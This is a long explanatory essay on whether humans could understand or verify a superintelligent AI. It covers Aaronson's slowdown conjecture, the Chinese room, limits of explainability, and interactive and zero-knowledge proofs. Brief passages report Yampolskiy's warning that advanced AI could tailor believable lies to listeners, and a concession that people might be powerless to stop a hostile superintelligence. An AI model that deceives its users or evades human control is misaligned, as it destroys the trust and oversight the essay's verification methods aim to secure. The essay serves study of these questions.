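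### A theorem, two theses and a conjecture

Turing's theorem about universal machines is the only mathematical part of Aaronson's argument. It applies directly to an AI that runs on ordinary digital hardware, because such an AI is a program.

The theorem depends on an unlimited supply of paper. A brain has limited memory, so a person without paper is like the automaton with 100 states, but with vastly more states. Lou Scheffer, another reader in the 2012 discussion, used this to argue that some patterns of behaviour must be too complex for an unaided human to tell apart from random noise, however long the human looks. But Scheffer agreed that humans could always build a machine with enough memory to find the pattern. The conjecture therefore has to allow the person to use paper and computers.

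Aaronson needed the Church–Turing thesis to extend the theorem to all possible AIs. The original thesis says that a Turing machine can compute anything a person can compute by following a fixed procedure. Aaronson needed a broader version, which says that a Turing machine can simulate any physical system, including an AI built from unfamiliar hardware. Nobody can prove the broader version, because it is a claim about nature. Some theorists have described devices that could compute things a Turing machine cannot, but nobody has built one, and current physics gives little reason to expect one.

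People sometimes reject this step by denying that the brain is a computer. The physicist Roger Penrose has long argued that human understanding goes beyond anything a Turing machine can do. If he is right, the conjecture is not weakened, because digital AI would still be limited to what a Turing machine can do, while humans would not. The conjecture would be threatened only if some AI could use physics that goes beyond Turing machines and humans could not.

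Aaronson also relied on what he called the "human computer thesis", that a sufficiently careful and intelligent person can learn to carry out any program step by step with pencil and paper. He did not extend this to all humans, and suggested a B- in his undergraduate course as the threshold. This is the safest of the unproved steps, at least for short programs, since "computer" was a job title before electronic computers existed, for people who did calculations by following written instructions.

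If the theses hold, a person with enough time and paper can trace any AI's computation. Aaronson went further and said that the person could "eventually figure out what the superhuman AI was doing and why". Turing's theorem guarantees that a correct simulation gives the same outputs as the original, but not that anyone can explain them. The claim that tracing a computation leads to understanding it is therefore a conjecture. Several readers attacked it immediately, and Aaronson did not answer them there.

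One can accept universality without accepting this last step. In Wolfram's *Future of Science Technology QA November 14 2025 Transcript* (2025), Stephen Wolfram considers a neural network of the kind used in modern AI, but with randomly scrambled weights. He thinks its computation is, by any definition, as sophisticated as a trained network's. Yet he calls it incomprehensible to humans, because it doesn't resemble anything we are used to. On this view, all these systems are equally sophisticated, and we understand only the ones that happen to think somewhat as we do. Wolfram doesn't say whether long study could change that, which is the subject of Aaronson's conjecture.

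### Deutsch's universal explainers

In 2012, Aaronson named the physicist David Deutsch, a founder of the theory of quantum computing, as an ally. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), Deutsch argues that humans are "universal explainers", able to create any explanation that can be created.

Deutsch replies there to the astronomer Martin Rees, who had suggested that some aspects of reality may be beyond the capacity of our brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. If "capacity" means speed and memory, Deutsch argues, then computers can make up for what we lack, as pencil and paper have done for centuries. He quotes a remark he attributes to Einstein: "My pencil and I are more clever than I." If it means some quality of mind that no tool could supply, then Deutsch thinks Rees is claiming that the world is not explicable, which Deutsch regards as little different from appealing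 to the supernatural.

The part about tools is persuasive. Nobody can hold a modern weather forecast in their head, but computers still help meteorologists understand the weather better. The part about the supernatural seems hasty. Chimpanzees can't understand quantum theory, but the theory is explicable and their inability to understand it isn't supernatural. Rees's argument only requires that humans could be in the same position with some other theory.

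Deutsch's answer depends on a threshold, the ability to create explanations. In his view, humans have this ability and chimpanzees do not, and once a species has it there is nothing further to acquire. He compares this to systems for writing numbers. Tally marks and Roman numerals become unworkable for large numbers, but a system of ten digits whose values depend on their position can express any whole number, so no future system could write more whole numbers. Similarly, human brains evolved to deal with life on the savannah, but people have gone on to explain how stars shine.

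This is evidence that human understanding extends far beyond its origins, but not that it is unlimited. If there were explanations we could not create, we would not have a list of them. It is easy to see why ten digits are enough to write every whole number, but nobody has defined "explanation" precisely enough to support a similar proof that human minds can create every explanation.

Deutsch and Aaronson agree that there is a threshold, that humans have crossed it, and that paper and computers can supply the speed and memory we lack. The slowdown conjecture is about understanding an existing AI that someone has slowed down for us, and it leaves open whether humans could have come up with the AI's ideas. Deutsch goes further and holds that humans can create the explanations themselves. He also holds that a true AI would be another universal explainer, and so a person in the same sense as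 we are. He concludes that there can be no superhuman minds, only faster thinking with more working memory.

The two arguments also have different premises. Deutsch distinguishes explaining from computing, because an ordinary laptop is a universal computer but explains nothing. So he avoids the objection that tracing a computation's steps isn't the same as understanding it, but he can't use Turing's theorem to support his claim.

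### What Aaronson has said since

Aaronson's later writing does not fit easily with the picture of AI as a faster human. In 2022 the psychologist Steven Pinker argued that "superintelligence" was not a useful idea. In *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, Aaronson replied that he meant something that surpassed the mathematician John von Neumann in understanding and insight, not just in memory or calculation speed, by as much as von Neumann surpassed the average person. He wrote that evolution had kept the brain small enough to pass through the birth canal and had not optimised it for algebraic number theory, so he saw no reason to think it was near the limits of what physics allows.

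This is consistent with the conjecture, since undergraduates who could never have proved von Neumann's theorems learn some of them every year. They learn them from teachers and textbooks rather than by following von Neumann's own reasoning at a slower speed. If AI systems differ from us in insight as well as speed, slowing them down may be less useful than having them explain themselves.

Being able to understand an AI also doesn't mean being able to control it. In the 2022 lecture, Aaronson granted for the sake of argument that people might be as powerless to stop a hostile superintelligence as chimpanzees are to stop us. That could be so even if the conjecture is true. If k = 10,000, people would need about 27 years to work out everything the AI did in one day.

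In recent years, Aaronson has come closest to the old question in a September 2024 conversation about ethics, *My podcast with Dan Faggella*. Faggella suggested that a future AI's moral values would probably be as incomprehensible to us as ours are to a sea snail. Aaronson answered that principles such as the Golden Rule might be universal, so that every thriving civilisation would agree on them as it would agree that 5 is prime. This resembles his 2008 argument, except that the common ground is a set of truths instead of an ability to compute. He was also less confident than in 2008, and said that if our AI descendants' morality turned out to be utterly alien, he would find it hard to have any preferences about their future.

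By September 2026, Aaronson had come to think that he had been wrong about AI and that the Singularity had already started (*The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, 2026). He wrote that probably no human had yet read and understood OpenAI's 166-page solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. He wanted to keep insight and understanding at the centre of mathematics for as long as possible, but acknowledged that this might one day become unsustainable.

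None of these pieces withdraws or repeats the slowdown conjecture. The concern in 2026 is whether people will keep making the effort to understand, and a proof that they can understand would not settle that. *Un matematician celebru este uluit de descoperirile recente făcute cu AI*, a Romanian news report on a later post in which Aaronson marvelled at the November proofs, adds that fully understanding them could take years of study.

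## Is following a computation the same as understanding it?

In an online discussion of Aaronson's slowdown conjecture, Yudkowsky accepted its premises that a superintelligence would be a Turing machine and that a person might have to slow it down by a factor of 10²⁰ to follow it. But he thought the same reasoning might imply that a dog could understand calculus, because a "well-trained high-speed immortal dog" could carry out the steps of Mathematica, a program that solves calculus problems. He wasn't sure that Aaronson meant to imply this.

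The dog would need to learn only about two dozen responses, because some universal Turing machines have only about two dozen rules. Suppose the machine's tape is a row of cards on the floor, and a coloured light shows its current state. The dog looks at the light and the nearest card, swaps the card for another, presses a button that changes the light, and steps left or right. The trainer encodes Mathematica and a calculus problem in the cards at the start. After a very long time, the cards contain the answer for anyone who can read them, but nobody would say that the dog understands it.

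Aaronson set humans apart because we can give a human an arbitrary program. But here the program is in the cards, so the dog can run any program without learning new rules. Perhaps no real dog could reliably apply even two dozen rules. That would make humans better than dogs at following rules, but it wouldn't make following rules the same as understanding.

### The person in the room

A person who only followed the rules would do no better than the dog. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, the philosopher John Searle (1980), who knows no Chinese, imagined being locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a book of rules in English. The rules specify which symbols to hand back in response to others, based only on their shapes. Unknown to Searle, one batch is a story, perhaps about a customer who gets a burnt hamburger and storms out without paying, and another is a list of questions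 about it. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he doesn't know they are about a restaurant.

Searle argued against the claim that a suitably programmed computer literally understands. The slowdown conjecture is about the person tracing the computation, and an older example illustrates that case as well. Turing wrote a chess program for people to carry out on paper, and the person following it need not know that the symbols are chess moves, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* explains.

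The most common objection to Searle, the systems reply, holds that the person is only one part of a system that also includes the rule book, the symbols and the scratch paper, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that one person could memorise all of it, work outdoors, and still not know which symbol means hamburger. In *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980), the computer scientist John McCarthy called the person Mr. Hyde and the memorised process Dr. Jekyll. He argued that the process could understand Chinese, but expected everyone to agree that the person does not.

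So Searle and these critics disagree about whether a computer could understand, but agree that the person following the rules does not. If the systems reply is right, someone who traces an AI's thoughts on paper creates a second understanding of them without understanding them any better himself. Arbital excludes this case when it asks whether a superintelligence could have powers that nobody can explain to us, even after we have seen them. It grants that in a "trivial sense" we could always use external storage and simple rules to simulate another mind that understood them. Its question is whether we would be like a chimpanzee looking at an air conditioner, or like a medieval person who only needs a lesson.

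Other critics think Searle's scenario is impossible. *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* (2021) treats the rule book as a table that lists a reply to every possible query. The table grows exponentially with the length of the query. With 3,000 Chinese characters, there are more than 10³⁴⁷ possible texts of 100 characters, so nobody could store or search the table. Aaronson had discussed the same kind of table, which is finite if conversations have a maximum length but would not fit inside the observed universe.

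Searle's argument allows any program, so it doesn't depend on a table. But the size problem matters for the person in the room, because a rule book small enough to exist has to rely on regularities in the Chinese language and in the world, for example that customers who storm out usually haven't eaten. Someone who studied the book instead of just following it could find some of these patterns, though without contact with the outside world they might never learn that one of the symbols means hamburger.

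A person studying a slowed-down AI could see what it reads and what happens when it acts, and could pause it, change something and run it again. The Chinese room shows that following a program does not by itself produce understanding, but someone who investigates the program with this access to the world it deals with might still understand it.

### Knowing every step and answering "what if"

The philosopher Paul Humphreys, writing about computer simulations, called a process epistemically opaque to a person if they do not know all the elements of it that matter to what they learn from it. The process is essentially opaque if, given the kind of being they are, they cannot know all those elements. GPT-3's calculations are essentially opaque to anyone with a human lifespan, since tracing a single word takes about 55,000 years. The slowdown conjecture avoids this kind of opacity by assuming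 the person has more time.

But a computation can be transparent to someone who does not understand it. Someone who has memorised the rule book in Searle's Chinese room knows every step that leads to an answer, but still does not know what the answer is about.

Another philosopher, James Woodward, holds that an explanation enables people to say what would have happened if things had been different. The formula for a pendulum does this. The time a small swing takes is proportional to the square root of the pendulum's length, so a pendulum four times as long takes twice as long to swing. People can also use the formula to work out, without going to the Moon, that the same pendulum would take about 2.4 times as long to swing there, because gravity is about a sixth as strong.

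The dog with the cards can also answer "what if" questions, in a way, by starting again from the first card when the trainer changes the problem. A calculus student answers with far less work. The student knows that integrating x² means raising the power by one and dividing by the new power, which gives x³/3, and so can say at once that the integral of x⁵ is x⁶/6. The student can also see that the rule fails for x⁻¹, where it would mean dividing by zero, while the dog can only report whatever Mathematica puts on the cards.

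So the student has grasped the rule, while the dog has at most followed the computation. Slowing an AI down lets a person repeat its computation, but they can find shortcuts like the student's only if such shortcuts exist and a human mind can use them.

### Could some ideas be closed to us?

In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), the philosopher Colin McGinn calls a mind cognitively closed to a theory if it cannot form the concepts needed to understand that theory. Monkeys, for example, presumably cannot grasp the idea of an electron. McGinn also imagines a mind that can form ideas only by copying what it perceives. It might notice that the behaviour of matter needs explaining, but it would stay puzzled forever because it could never think of atoms. Human minds also evolved, so McGinn sees no guarantee that they can solve every problem they recognise.

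McGinn concedes that this establishes only a possibility, and argues separately that consciousness is an actual case. Part of the argument concerns bats, which navigate by echoes. A theory that fully explained how a bat's brain produces its experiences would tell us what those experiences are like. But McGinn thinks nobody can form the concept of a kind of experience they have never had, just as someone born blind cannot grasp what seeing red is like, so we could not understand the theory. Even if this is right, the argument depends on a special feature of experience, and doesn't carry over to a proof or the design of a drug.

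McGinn draws on the linguist Noam Chomsky, who separated "problems", which human minds are equipped to solve, from "mysteries", which they are not. Chomsky suggested that the causes of human behaviour might be a mystery. The philosopher Thomas Nagel argued that reality may have properties we can never grasp. McGinn notes, however, that Nagel was more hopeful about consciousness and thought people might devise new concepts to describe it objectively.

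Claims that something will always be a mystery have a poor record. In the 17th century, the philosopher John Locke thought the true science of matter would always be beyond us, and McGinn admits that Locke now looks wrong. This is a good reason to distrust any particular list of mysteries, but it is weaker evidence that no mysteries exist, for the same reason that past human successes do not prove Deutsch right.

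Michael Vlerick and Maarten Boudry reply in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* (2017) that McGinn confuses being unable to grasp a theory intuitively with being unable to state it and work with it. In quantum mechanics, for example, nobody can picture something that behaves as both a wave and a particle, but physicists can calculate how moving a detector will change the result of an experiment. If understanding a theory means being able to work out such results, those physicists understand quantum mechanics well, however strange it feels. The reply does not show that people could understand a theory whose concepts they can't form at all, if any such theory exists.

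### How much one mind can hold

A theory could also use only familiar concepts but have too many parts for a person to hold in mind. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, compares people, who hold roughly seven items in short-term memory, with a machine that can hold a trillion. He argues that such a machine might as well have unlimited capacity to an unaided person.

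People have several ways of doing more with the seven items they can hold in working memory, and one is notation. Someone multiplying two long numbers on paper needs to keep only a few digits in mind because the page holds the rest. But a page only stores information, so a person can look up any line of a thousand-page argument and still be unable to see how line 10 affects line 40,000.

Another is chunking, which means treating several items as one. The fifteen digits 149162536496481 are hard to remember until one sees that they are the squares of the numbers from 1 to 9. After that, one only has to remember the rule, which also gives the tenth square. Chunking greatly raises the limit, and much of education consists of building chunks. But it works only where there is a pattern, so it doesn't help with fifteen random digits.

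People can also divide the work. Probably nobody could build a modern laptop from raw materials alone, but teams of specialists can build, repair and improve one because a chip designer needs to know only a few facts about a transistor, and a programmer only a few facts about the chip. If a thousand parts each affect just the next one, there are 999 connections, but if each part affects every other, there are 499,500, and no specialist can safely ignore the rest.

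A team may fit the parts together neatly without any member understanding the result. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry retells a 1961 story by Anatoly Mickevich in which 1,400 mathematics students sit in a stadium and pass binary numbers to their neighbours for four hours. The next day they learn that they have translated a sentence from Portuguese into Russian. The laptop engineers are in a better position, because each of them knows what their part is for.

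### Does an explanation have to be perfect?

Yampolskiy claims that some decisions made by advanced AI will have no explanation that is both completely accurate and comprehensible, and that some completely accurate explanations will be impossible for any human to understand. His example is a neural network that approves or refuses loans using a hundred facts about the applicant. A full account, with every fact and every weight, would be useless to the applicant. An account that mentions only the two most important facts is easy to understand but inaccurate, because the other 98 also contributed.

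He supports this with a counting argument. There are 2ᴺ strings of N binary digits but only 2ᴺ − 1 shorter ones, so no method can shorten every string without losing information. He infers that some decisions cannot have a complete explanation that is shorter than the data and the model behind them. The counting is correct, but it doesn't show that the decisions people care about are among the incompressible ones. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) give some reason for optimism in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They note that a network can succeed on new cases only to the extent that it has learned some structure, and that structure makes compression possible. A network trained on random data can memorise it but cannot generalise. Still, a real pattern can require a very long description, as the patterns of a natural language probably do.

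Yampolskiy also appeals to Gödel's proof that some true mathematical statements have no proof in a given formal system. He treats an AI's decisions as statements and explanations as proofs, and concludes that some decisions cannot be explained. But if an AI made a decision by a finite computation, a list of the steps proves that the computation produced it. There may be no proof that the decision was right, but then the AI had no such proof either.

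The comparison with children is more persuasive. Parents asked where babies come from give a simplified or false answer, and Yampolskiy expects a similar gap between a superintelligence and us. He suggests that no human could understand a concept requiring an IQ above 250, since nobody has scored that high. That figure is speculation, because nobody has shown that any concept requires such a score. Yampolskiy also grants that understanding an algorithm takes less intelligence than inventing it, and that people with infinite time could in theory understand what superintelligent systems can. So he and Aaronson mostly disagree about whether being able to understand something in theory matters.

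The larger weakness is the demand for complete accuracy. Suppose a lender adds up points for each fact and approves anyone who reaches 600. An applicant scores 450, mainly because of missed payments and a low income, and better results on the other 98 facts could have added at most 100 points. The explanation "you missed payments and your income is low" leaves out those 98 facts but still fully accounts for the refusal. It would not fully account for refusing an applicant who scored 595, because the other facts could have made up the difference. In a neural network, the effect of one fact can depend on all the others, so it is harder to show that the omitted facts could not have changed the outcome.

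How much detail an explanation needs also depends on what a person wants to know. The applicant wants to know what to change before applying again, and two facts may be enough. A regulator checking whether the lender discriminates by postcode might find that the short explanation omits the one fact they need. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conclude that a network can only be interpreted at some chosen level of precision, and that the right level depends on the interpreter's goals.

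Two recent mathematical results support settling for partial explanations. Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, proves that any explanation much simpler than a model must differ from it on some input. But an explanation of how the model behaves near one case can be simpler than one that covers every case. For example, if a score changes only slowly as the facts change, a single number describes it well enough for applicants who closely resemble one another.

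In *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, Suzuki and Wang (2026) prove a limit that holds even for single answers. Roughly, for a given question, the length of a completely faithful explanation plus a measure of how little probability the AI gave the right answer is at least the length of the shortest program that turns the question into that answer. So if the world is complicated and the AI predicts it well, a completely faithful explanation must be long. They advise giving up complete faithfulness and explaining the parts that matter for the task.

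Their advice is sensible, but for short answers the theorem is weaker than it looks. A program can always print the answer, so the shortest program is never much longer than the answer. For an answer of 1,000 characters, the theorem cannot require an explanation much longer than 1,000 characters. "Explanation" here also means only a text from which a computer can recalculate the AI's probability for every possible answer. Such a text might still give a human reader no insight.

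### When can people grasp what an AI knows?

This suggests that a person can understand what an AI knows if a short explanation of it exists, the explanation uses concepts the person can learn, and someone is able and willing to give it.

The AI may be the only one that could give an explanation, and it may fail to. Most people can recognise a face but cannot say how, and an AI could be similarly unable to explain its skill. An AI might also lie. Yampolskiy warns that advanced systems could tailor believable falsehoods to the mental limits of particular listeners. Even when an AI does not intend to deceive, fluent language can make its argument persuasive without making it valid, as *Automation Without Understanding* (2026) points out. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), only 20% of 912 AI researchers gave better than even odds that users of typical leading systems in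 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for the systems' choices. This result concerns whether AI systems will explain themselves correctly, not whether people could follow a correct explanation.

A short explanation may still be useless to a human. A compressed file, for example, is shorter than the original, but reading it does not help anyone understand the contents. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the term "alien concepts" for ideas that affect what an AI does and that no translation or teaching could make comprehensible to humans. They conjecture that AI systems have few or no important concepts of this kind, and call this the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. The principle resembles Deutsch's view that humans are universal explainers. Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer no argument for it, and leave open how to define the class of minds it covers. Trying to teach a particular concept may be the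 only way to find out whether humans can understand it.

How short an explanation must be depends on who has to use it. An AI that can hold a trillion items could work with one that no person would live long enough to read. But some knowledge is opaque to every mind, including the AI's, because it has no explanation shorter than a complete list of the facts. Rao shows that this is the shortest explanation for functions that assign their outputs at random. Some entries in chess endgame tables, which record the best move in every position with only a few pieces left, may come close to this. Suppose an AI has memorised the results of a million coin tosses. It can report the 500,000th instantly, and a person with a printed list can find it in a minute or two. Neither can explain why that toss came up heads, or work out the result from the other 999,999.

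## Can people check an answer they could never have found?

Someone who cannot explain an answer may still be able to check it. For example, they can check two proposed factors of an RSA number by multiplying them. Complexity theory studies which answers a person can check when they can do only a modest amount of calculation and the machine can do any amount.

### The gap between finding and checking

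*Algebraic Methods for Interactive Proof Systems* (Lund, Fortnow and colleagues, 1992) describes NP as a contest between a prover and a verifier. The prover has unlimited computing power and tries to persuade the verifier, who can perform only a polynomial number of steps, that the answer to a question is yes. A prover can succeed if and only if the answer is yes.

One example is three-colouring. A graph is a set of dots, some of them joined by lines, and the prover claims that three colours are enough to colour the dots so that no line joins two dots of the same colour. With 100 dots there are 3¹⁰⁰ possible colourings, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷. If the prover sends a colouring that works, the verifier only has to check each line, and there are at most 4,950 of them.

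Gödel's question of whether a statement has a proof of at most n symbols fits the same pattern. Aaronson points out that it is NP-complete, so a fast method for answering it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Three-colouring is also NP-complete, which means anyone can convert the search for a proof into the search for a colouring of some large graph.

Checking is harder when the answer is no. Nobody knows a short message that would convince the verifier that a graph has no three-colouring, and the prover cannot practically list 5 × 10⁴⁷ failed colourings. Much of what people might want a powerful AI to tell them is also a claim that something does not exist, such as a defence that saves Black or a certain kind of flaw in a design.

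### Letting the verifier ask questions

According to MIT's lecture notes *SumCheck* (2026), in the mid-1980s Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff let the verifier question the prover and make random choices, and they accepted a small chance of error. In an interactive proof, the verifier must accept a true claim with probability at least 2/3, and a false one with probability at most 1/3 whatever the prover does. The exact fractions don't matter, because the verifier can repeat the procedure and take the majority result.

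Aaronson's essay illustrates this with two graphs of about 10,000 dots each. Merlin, an all-powerful wizard whom nobody trusts, wants to convince King Arthur that the graphs are different, meaning that no relabelling of the dots turns one into the other. He could list every relabelling and show that each one fails, but the list would not fit in the observable universe. Instead, he invites Arthur to pick one of the graphs in secret, scramble its labels and ask which one it was. If the graphs differ, Merlin can always tell. If they are the same graph under different labels, the scrambled copy could have come from either, and Merlin can only guess. His chance of guessing right a hundred times in a row is one in 2¹⁰⁰, or about one in 10³⁰.

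Arthur also has to trust that Merlin cannot see into his study. If Merlin watched Arthur choose, he could answer every question correctly even if the two graphs were identical. So Arthur's certainty depends on a belief about the physical world as well as on mathematics, which is not true of an ordinary proof.

Theorists did not expect interaction to add much to NP, and a result by Lance Fortnow and Michael Sipser seemed to support them. Aaronson, in *PHYS771 Lecture 16*, illustrates it with an alien who claims that a string of 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ digits is all zeros. The alien can show us any digits we ask for, but if somebody secretly changed one digit to a 1, our conversation would almost certainly go as before. Fortnow and Sipser proved that no series of questions solves this problem.

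On 13 December 1989, Fortnow and three colleagues found a way around it for strings that a short formula generates. By 26 December, Adi Shamir had extended their method about as far as it could go, according to the timeline in *Lecture Notes 22*.

### The sumcheck protocol

Their method lets a verifier check the sum of a formula's values over a vast number of inputs while computing only one value of the formula. A small example includes all the steps. Let g(x, y) = xy + x + 1, with all arithmetic done modulo 101, which means that every result is replaced by its remainder after division by 101. The prover claims that the values of g at the four points where x and y are each 0 or 1 add up to 7.

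The prover first sums g over y alone, leaving x as an unknown X, and sends the result, 3X + 2. The verifier puts in X = 0 and X = 1, gets 2 and 5, and checks that they add up to 7, as claimed. But the prover might have made up 3X + 2 to fit. So the verifier picks a random number from 0 to 100, say 5, and works out that 3 × 5 + 2 = 17. If the prover was honest, 17 is the sum of g(5, 0) and g(5, 1), so the verifier now has to check a claim about two values of g instead of four.

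The prover now sends 5Y + 6, which is supposed to be g(5, Y). The verifier checks that its values at Y = 0 and Y = 1 add up to 17 (6 + 11), picks another random number, say 9, and gets 5 × 9 + 6 = 51. Only g(5, 9) is left to check, and the verifier can compute it without help as 45 + 5 + 1 = 51. The numbers match, so the verifier accepts.

Suppose the prover had claimed 8 instead of 7. It could not send 3X + 2, because 2 + 5 is not 8, so it would have to send something else, such as 4X + 2, which gives 2 + 6 = 8. The verifier rejects any expression with a higher power of X, because g has none. The prover must therefore send a straight line, and two different straight lines meet in at most one point, even modulo 101. The lines 4X + 2 and 3X + 2 meet only at X = 0. If the verifier picks 0, the false claim goes undetected, and the prover can answer truthfully from then on.

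If the verifier picks 5, the prover is committed to 22 when the true sum is 17. It has to send another false line, such as 10Y + 6, which gives 6 + 16 = 22 and meets the true line 5Y + 6 only at Y = 0. If the verifier then picks 9, the false line gives 96 but g(5, 9) is 51, so the verifier rejects the claim. In each of the two rounds, at most one of the 101 numbers the verifier can pick makes a false line agree with the true one, so the verifier accepts a false claim with probability at most 2/101, or about 2%.

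This works only because the prover has to send each line before it knows the verifier's number. A prover who knew that 5 was coming could have sent 59X + 25. Its values at X = 0 and X = 1 add up to 25 + 84 = 109, which is 8 modulo 101. At X = 5 it gives 320, which is 17 modulo 101, so after one round the prover's remaining claim would have been true.

MIT's notes prove that, in general, a false claim passes the check with probability at most md/p, where m is the number of variables in the formula, d is the highest power to which any variable is raised, and p is the prime modulus used for the arithmetic. Choosing a larger prime can make this probability as small as desired.

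Adding up four numbers is easy without a prover, but the same steps settle questions that nobody could settle directly. Aaronson's lecture explains how to turn logic into arithmetic. The condition "x or y or z" becomes 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y)(1 − z), which is 0 if all three variables are 0 and otherwise 1. The product of the expressions for all the conditions is 1 when every condition holds and otherwise 0. Summing this product over all settings of the variables counts the settings that satisfy every condition. To prove that a graph has no three-colouring, the prover writes the colouring rules as such conditions and proves that the sum is 0.

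One example has 100 variables and about 330 conditions, with each variable in at most ten of them. There are 2¹⁰⁰ possible settings, too many to try. With a prime just above 2¹⁰⁰, the verifier has less than a one in 10²⁷ chance of accepting a false claim. A person with pencil and paper could do the verifier's whole job in about three years of full-time work, at five seconds per one-digit multiplication.

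### Proving who wins at chess

Shamir's extension covers PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Theorists had already shown that no problem outside PSPACE has an interactive proof, so the problems with interactive proofs are exactly those in PSPACE. This theorem is usually written IP = PSPACE, where IP stands for interactive proofs. Researchers later proved that the verifier can check no additional problems even if both players have quantum computers and exchange quantum messages (Communications of the ACM's *Technical Perspective*).

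Chess on a board of any size, with a reasonable limit on the number of moves, is in PSPACE. "White can force a win" means White has a move such that, for every reply by Black, White has another move, and so on. A position has the value 1 if White can win it and 0 otherwise. If Black chooses between positions with values a and b, White needs both to be wins, so the value is ab. If White chooses, one win is enough, so the value is a + b − ab. Each product can double the powers in the formula, so a long game would produce expressions far too large to send. Shamir found a way to keep the powers low.

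*Lecture 17* (Aaronson, 2008) points out that an alien that beat every human at chess would only have shown that it was the better player. With Shamir's protocol, it could prove whether best play leads to a win for White, a win for Black, or a draw. The lecture describes the alien and the verifier switching from chess to a game about polynomials, in which the verifier's best strategy is to move at random. If the alien wins against random moves at this game, it could have won against anyone.

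The verifier would learn who wins, but would not get better at chess. They could play perfectly while the alien stayed by asking it to prove whether White would still be winning after each legal move. But they would be like a person who takes moves from Deep Blue.

Without the move limit, chess on boards of growing size would be too hard for a single prover, and the verifier would need two provers who cannot talk to each other, like a detective questioning two suspects in separate cells.

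No real AI has unlimited computing power, so the prover's workload also matters. In Shamir's protocol, the prover may need exponentially longer than it would take to find the answer. A 2008 protocol by Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Guy Rothblum avoids this for a large class of computations. According to MIT's notes, someone who rents computing power from a company they don't trust can use it to get a proof that the work was done correctly, and check that proof in much less time than the work took.

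One could ask for such a proof about a neural network. The original sumcheck needs exact arithmetic, while networks usually run on rounded numbers, but Bitan, DeStefano and colleagues extend it to approximate sums in *Sum-check protocol for approximate computations*. The proof would show only that a network with certain weights produced a certain answer, and it would be just as valid if that answer were wrong about the world.

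### Being convinced and learning nothing else

Arthur, in the example of the two graphs, ends up almost certain that they differ, but all Merlin ever tells him is which graph he started from, and he knew that already. He has no idea what makes the graphs different. He cannot even pass his certainty on to anyone else, because a transcript of the conversation proves nothing: Arthur could have written both sides of it himself. Theorists call such a proof zero-knowledge, since the verifier learns nothing except that the claim is true. (This version assumes that Arthur sticks to the rules. There is a more elaborate one for an Arthur who cheats.)

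Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson found a zero-knowledge proof for every problem in NP. In their proof for three-colouring, the prover has a valid colouring and wants to keep it secret. In each round, the prover randomly swaps the three colours, then sends the colour of every dot in a separate encrypted message. The verifier names one line, and the prover decrypts the messages for the two dots it joins. If the colours differ, the verifier goes on to another round with fresh encryption.

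If the graph has no valid colouring, at least one line must join two dots of the same colour. With 100 dots, the verifier picks such a line at least once every 4,950 rounds on average, so the chance that a false claim survives 100,000 rounds is less than two in a billion. If the claim is true, the verifier has seen only 100,000 pairs of different colours in random order, which anyone could have made up without knowing a valid colouring.

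This applies to all of mathematics, because any theorem with a formal proof can be converted into a colouring problem. In a 2011 example, Aaronson imagines a mathematician who has proved the Riemann hypothesis and fears that the experts will steal the credit. The mathematician could let them ask as many questions as they liked over the internet. They would become statistically certain that a proof exists, but learn nothing about it except roughly how long it could be.

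The protocol relies on encryption that the experts cannot break, since otherwise they could decrypt all the messages and piece the proof together. Lund and colleagues note that if suitable encryption exists, everything in PSPACE has a zero-knowledge proof. The alien could then convince us that White wins at chess without teaching us anything else about the game.

Mathematicians usually learn a great deal from one another's proofs, and hardly anyone who proves a theorem wants to hide the reasons. But zero-knowledge proofs show that a person can check an answer thoroughly, even for 100,000 rounds, without beginning to understand it.

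### Without a common language

All these proofs assume that prover and verifier agree on what their messages mean. *Towards Universal Semantic Communication* (Juba and Sudan, 2007) drops that assumption. In its example, an extraterrestrial named Alice contacts Bob by radio. She can solve problems far beyond him, and he wants her answers, but they share no language. The paper assumes only that Alice is helpful, meaning that some possible listener with no more computing power than Bob could get the answers from her, whatever messages she had exchanged before.

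Bob doesn't know how that listener would talk to Alice, so he guesses. Each guess is a program that translates his questions into signals and her signals into answers. He tries the programs one at a time, running an interactive proof with the translated Alice as the prover. If the translation is wrong, the proof fails and he tries the next program. A wrong translation is very unlikely to mislead him, because the guarantee of an interactive proof holds against any prover, including a garbled one. Eventually he reaches a translation that works.

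Juba and Sudan proved that Bob can obtain the answer to any problem in PSPACE in this way, but no more, however much Alice knows. If they shared a language and he trusted her completely, he could believe whatever she told him. Without a shared language, for every strategy Bob might adopt there is an Alice who would help somebody but whose signals mislead him, and he can tell her apart from the others only where he can verify what she says. Sudan (2009) stresses in *Universal Semantic Communication* that misunderstanding alone sets this limit, even if nobody intends to deceive. Mistrust sets the same limit when prover and verifier share a language.

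The search is too slow to be practical. Suppose that Alice ignores every message that does not begin with a password of 100 binary digits. Bob may have to try all of the roughly 10³⁰ possible passwords before she answers. Juba and Sudan used this example to prove that the time generally has to grow exponentially with the length of the translation program. In *Efficient Semantic Communication via Compatible Beliefs* (2011), they looked for faster methods for parties whose expectations of each other are compatible. People already share English with today's AI systems, so they don't face this delay. But a shared vocabulary doesn't guarantee shared meanings, so people may still misread a message, and the limit on what they can safely take from it still applies.

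It isn't clear that Bob has learned Alice's language. If she consistently used "left" for right and "clockwise" for anticlockwise, they could have long conversations that made perfect sense to both. Sudan answers the question of whether Bob learns the language with "Formally No!" but "Functionally Yes!", because otherwise Bob could not be solving such hard problems.

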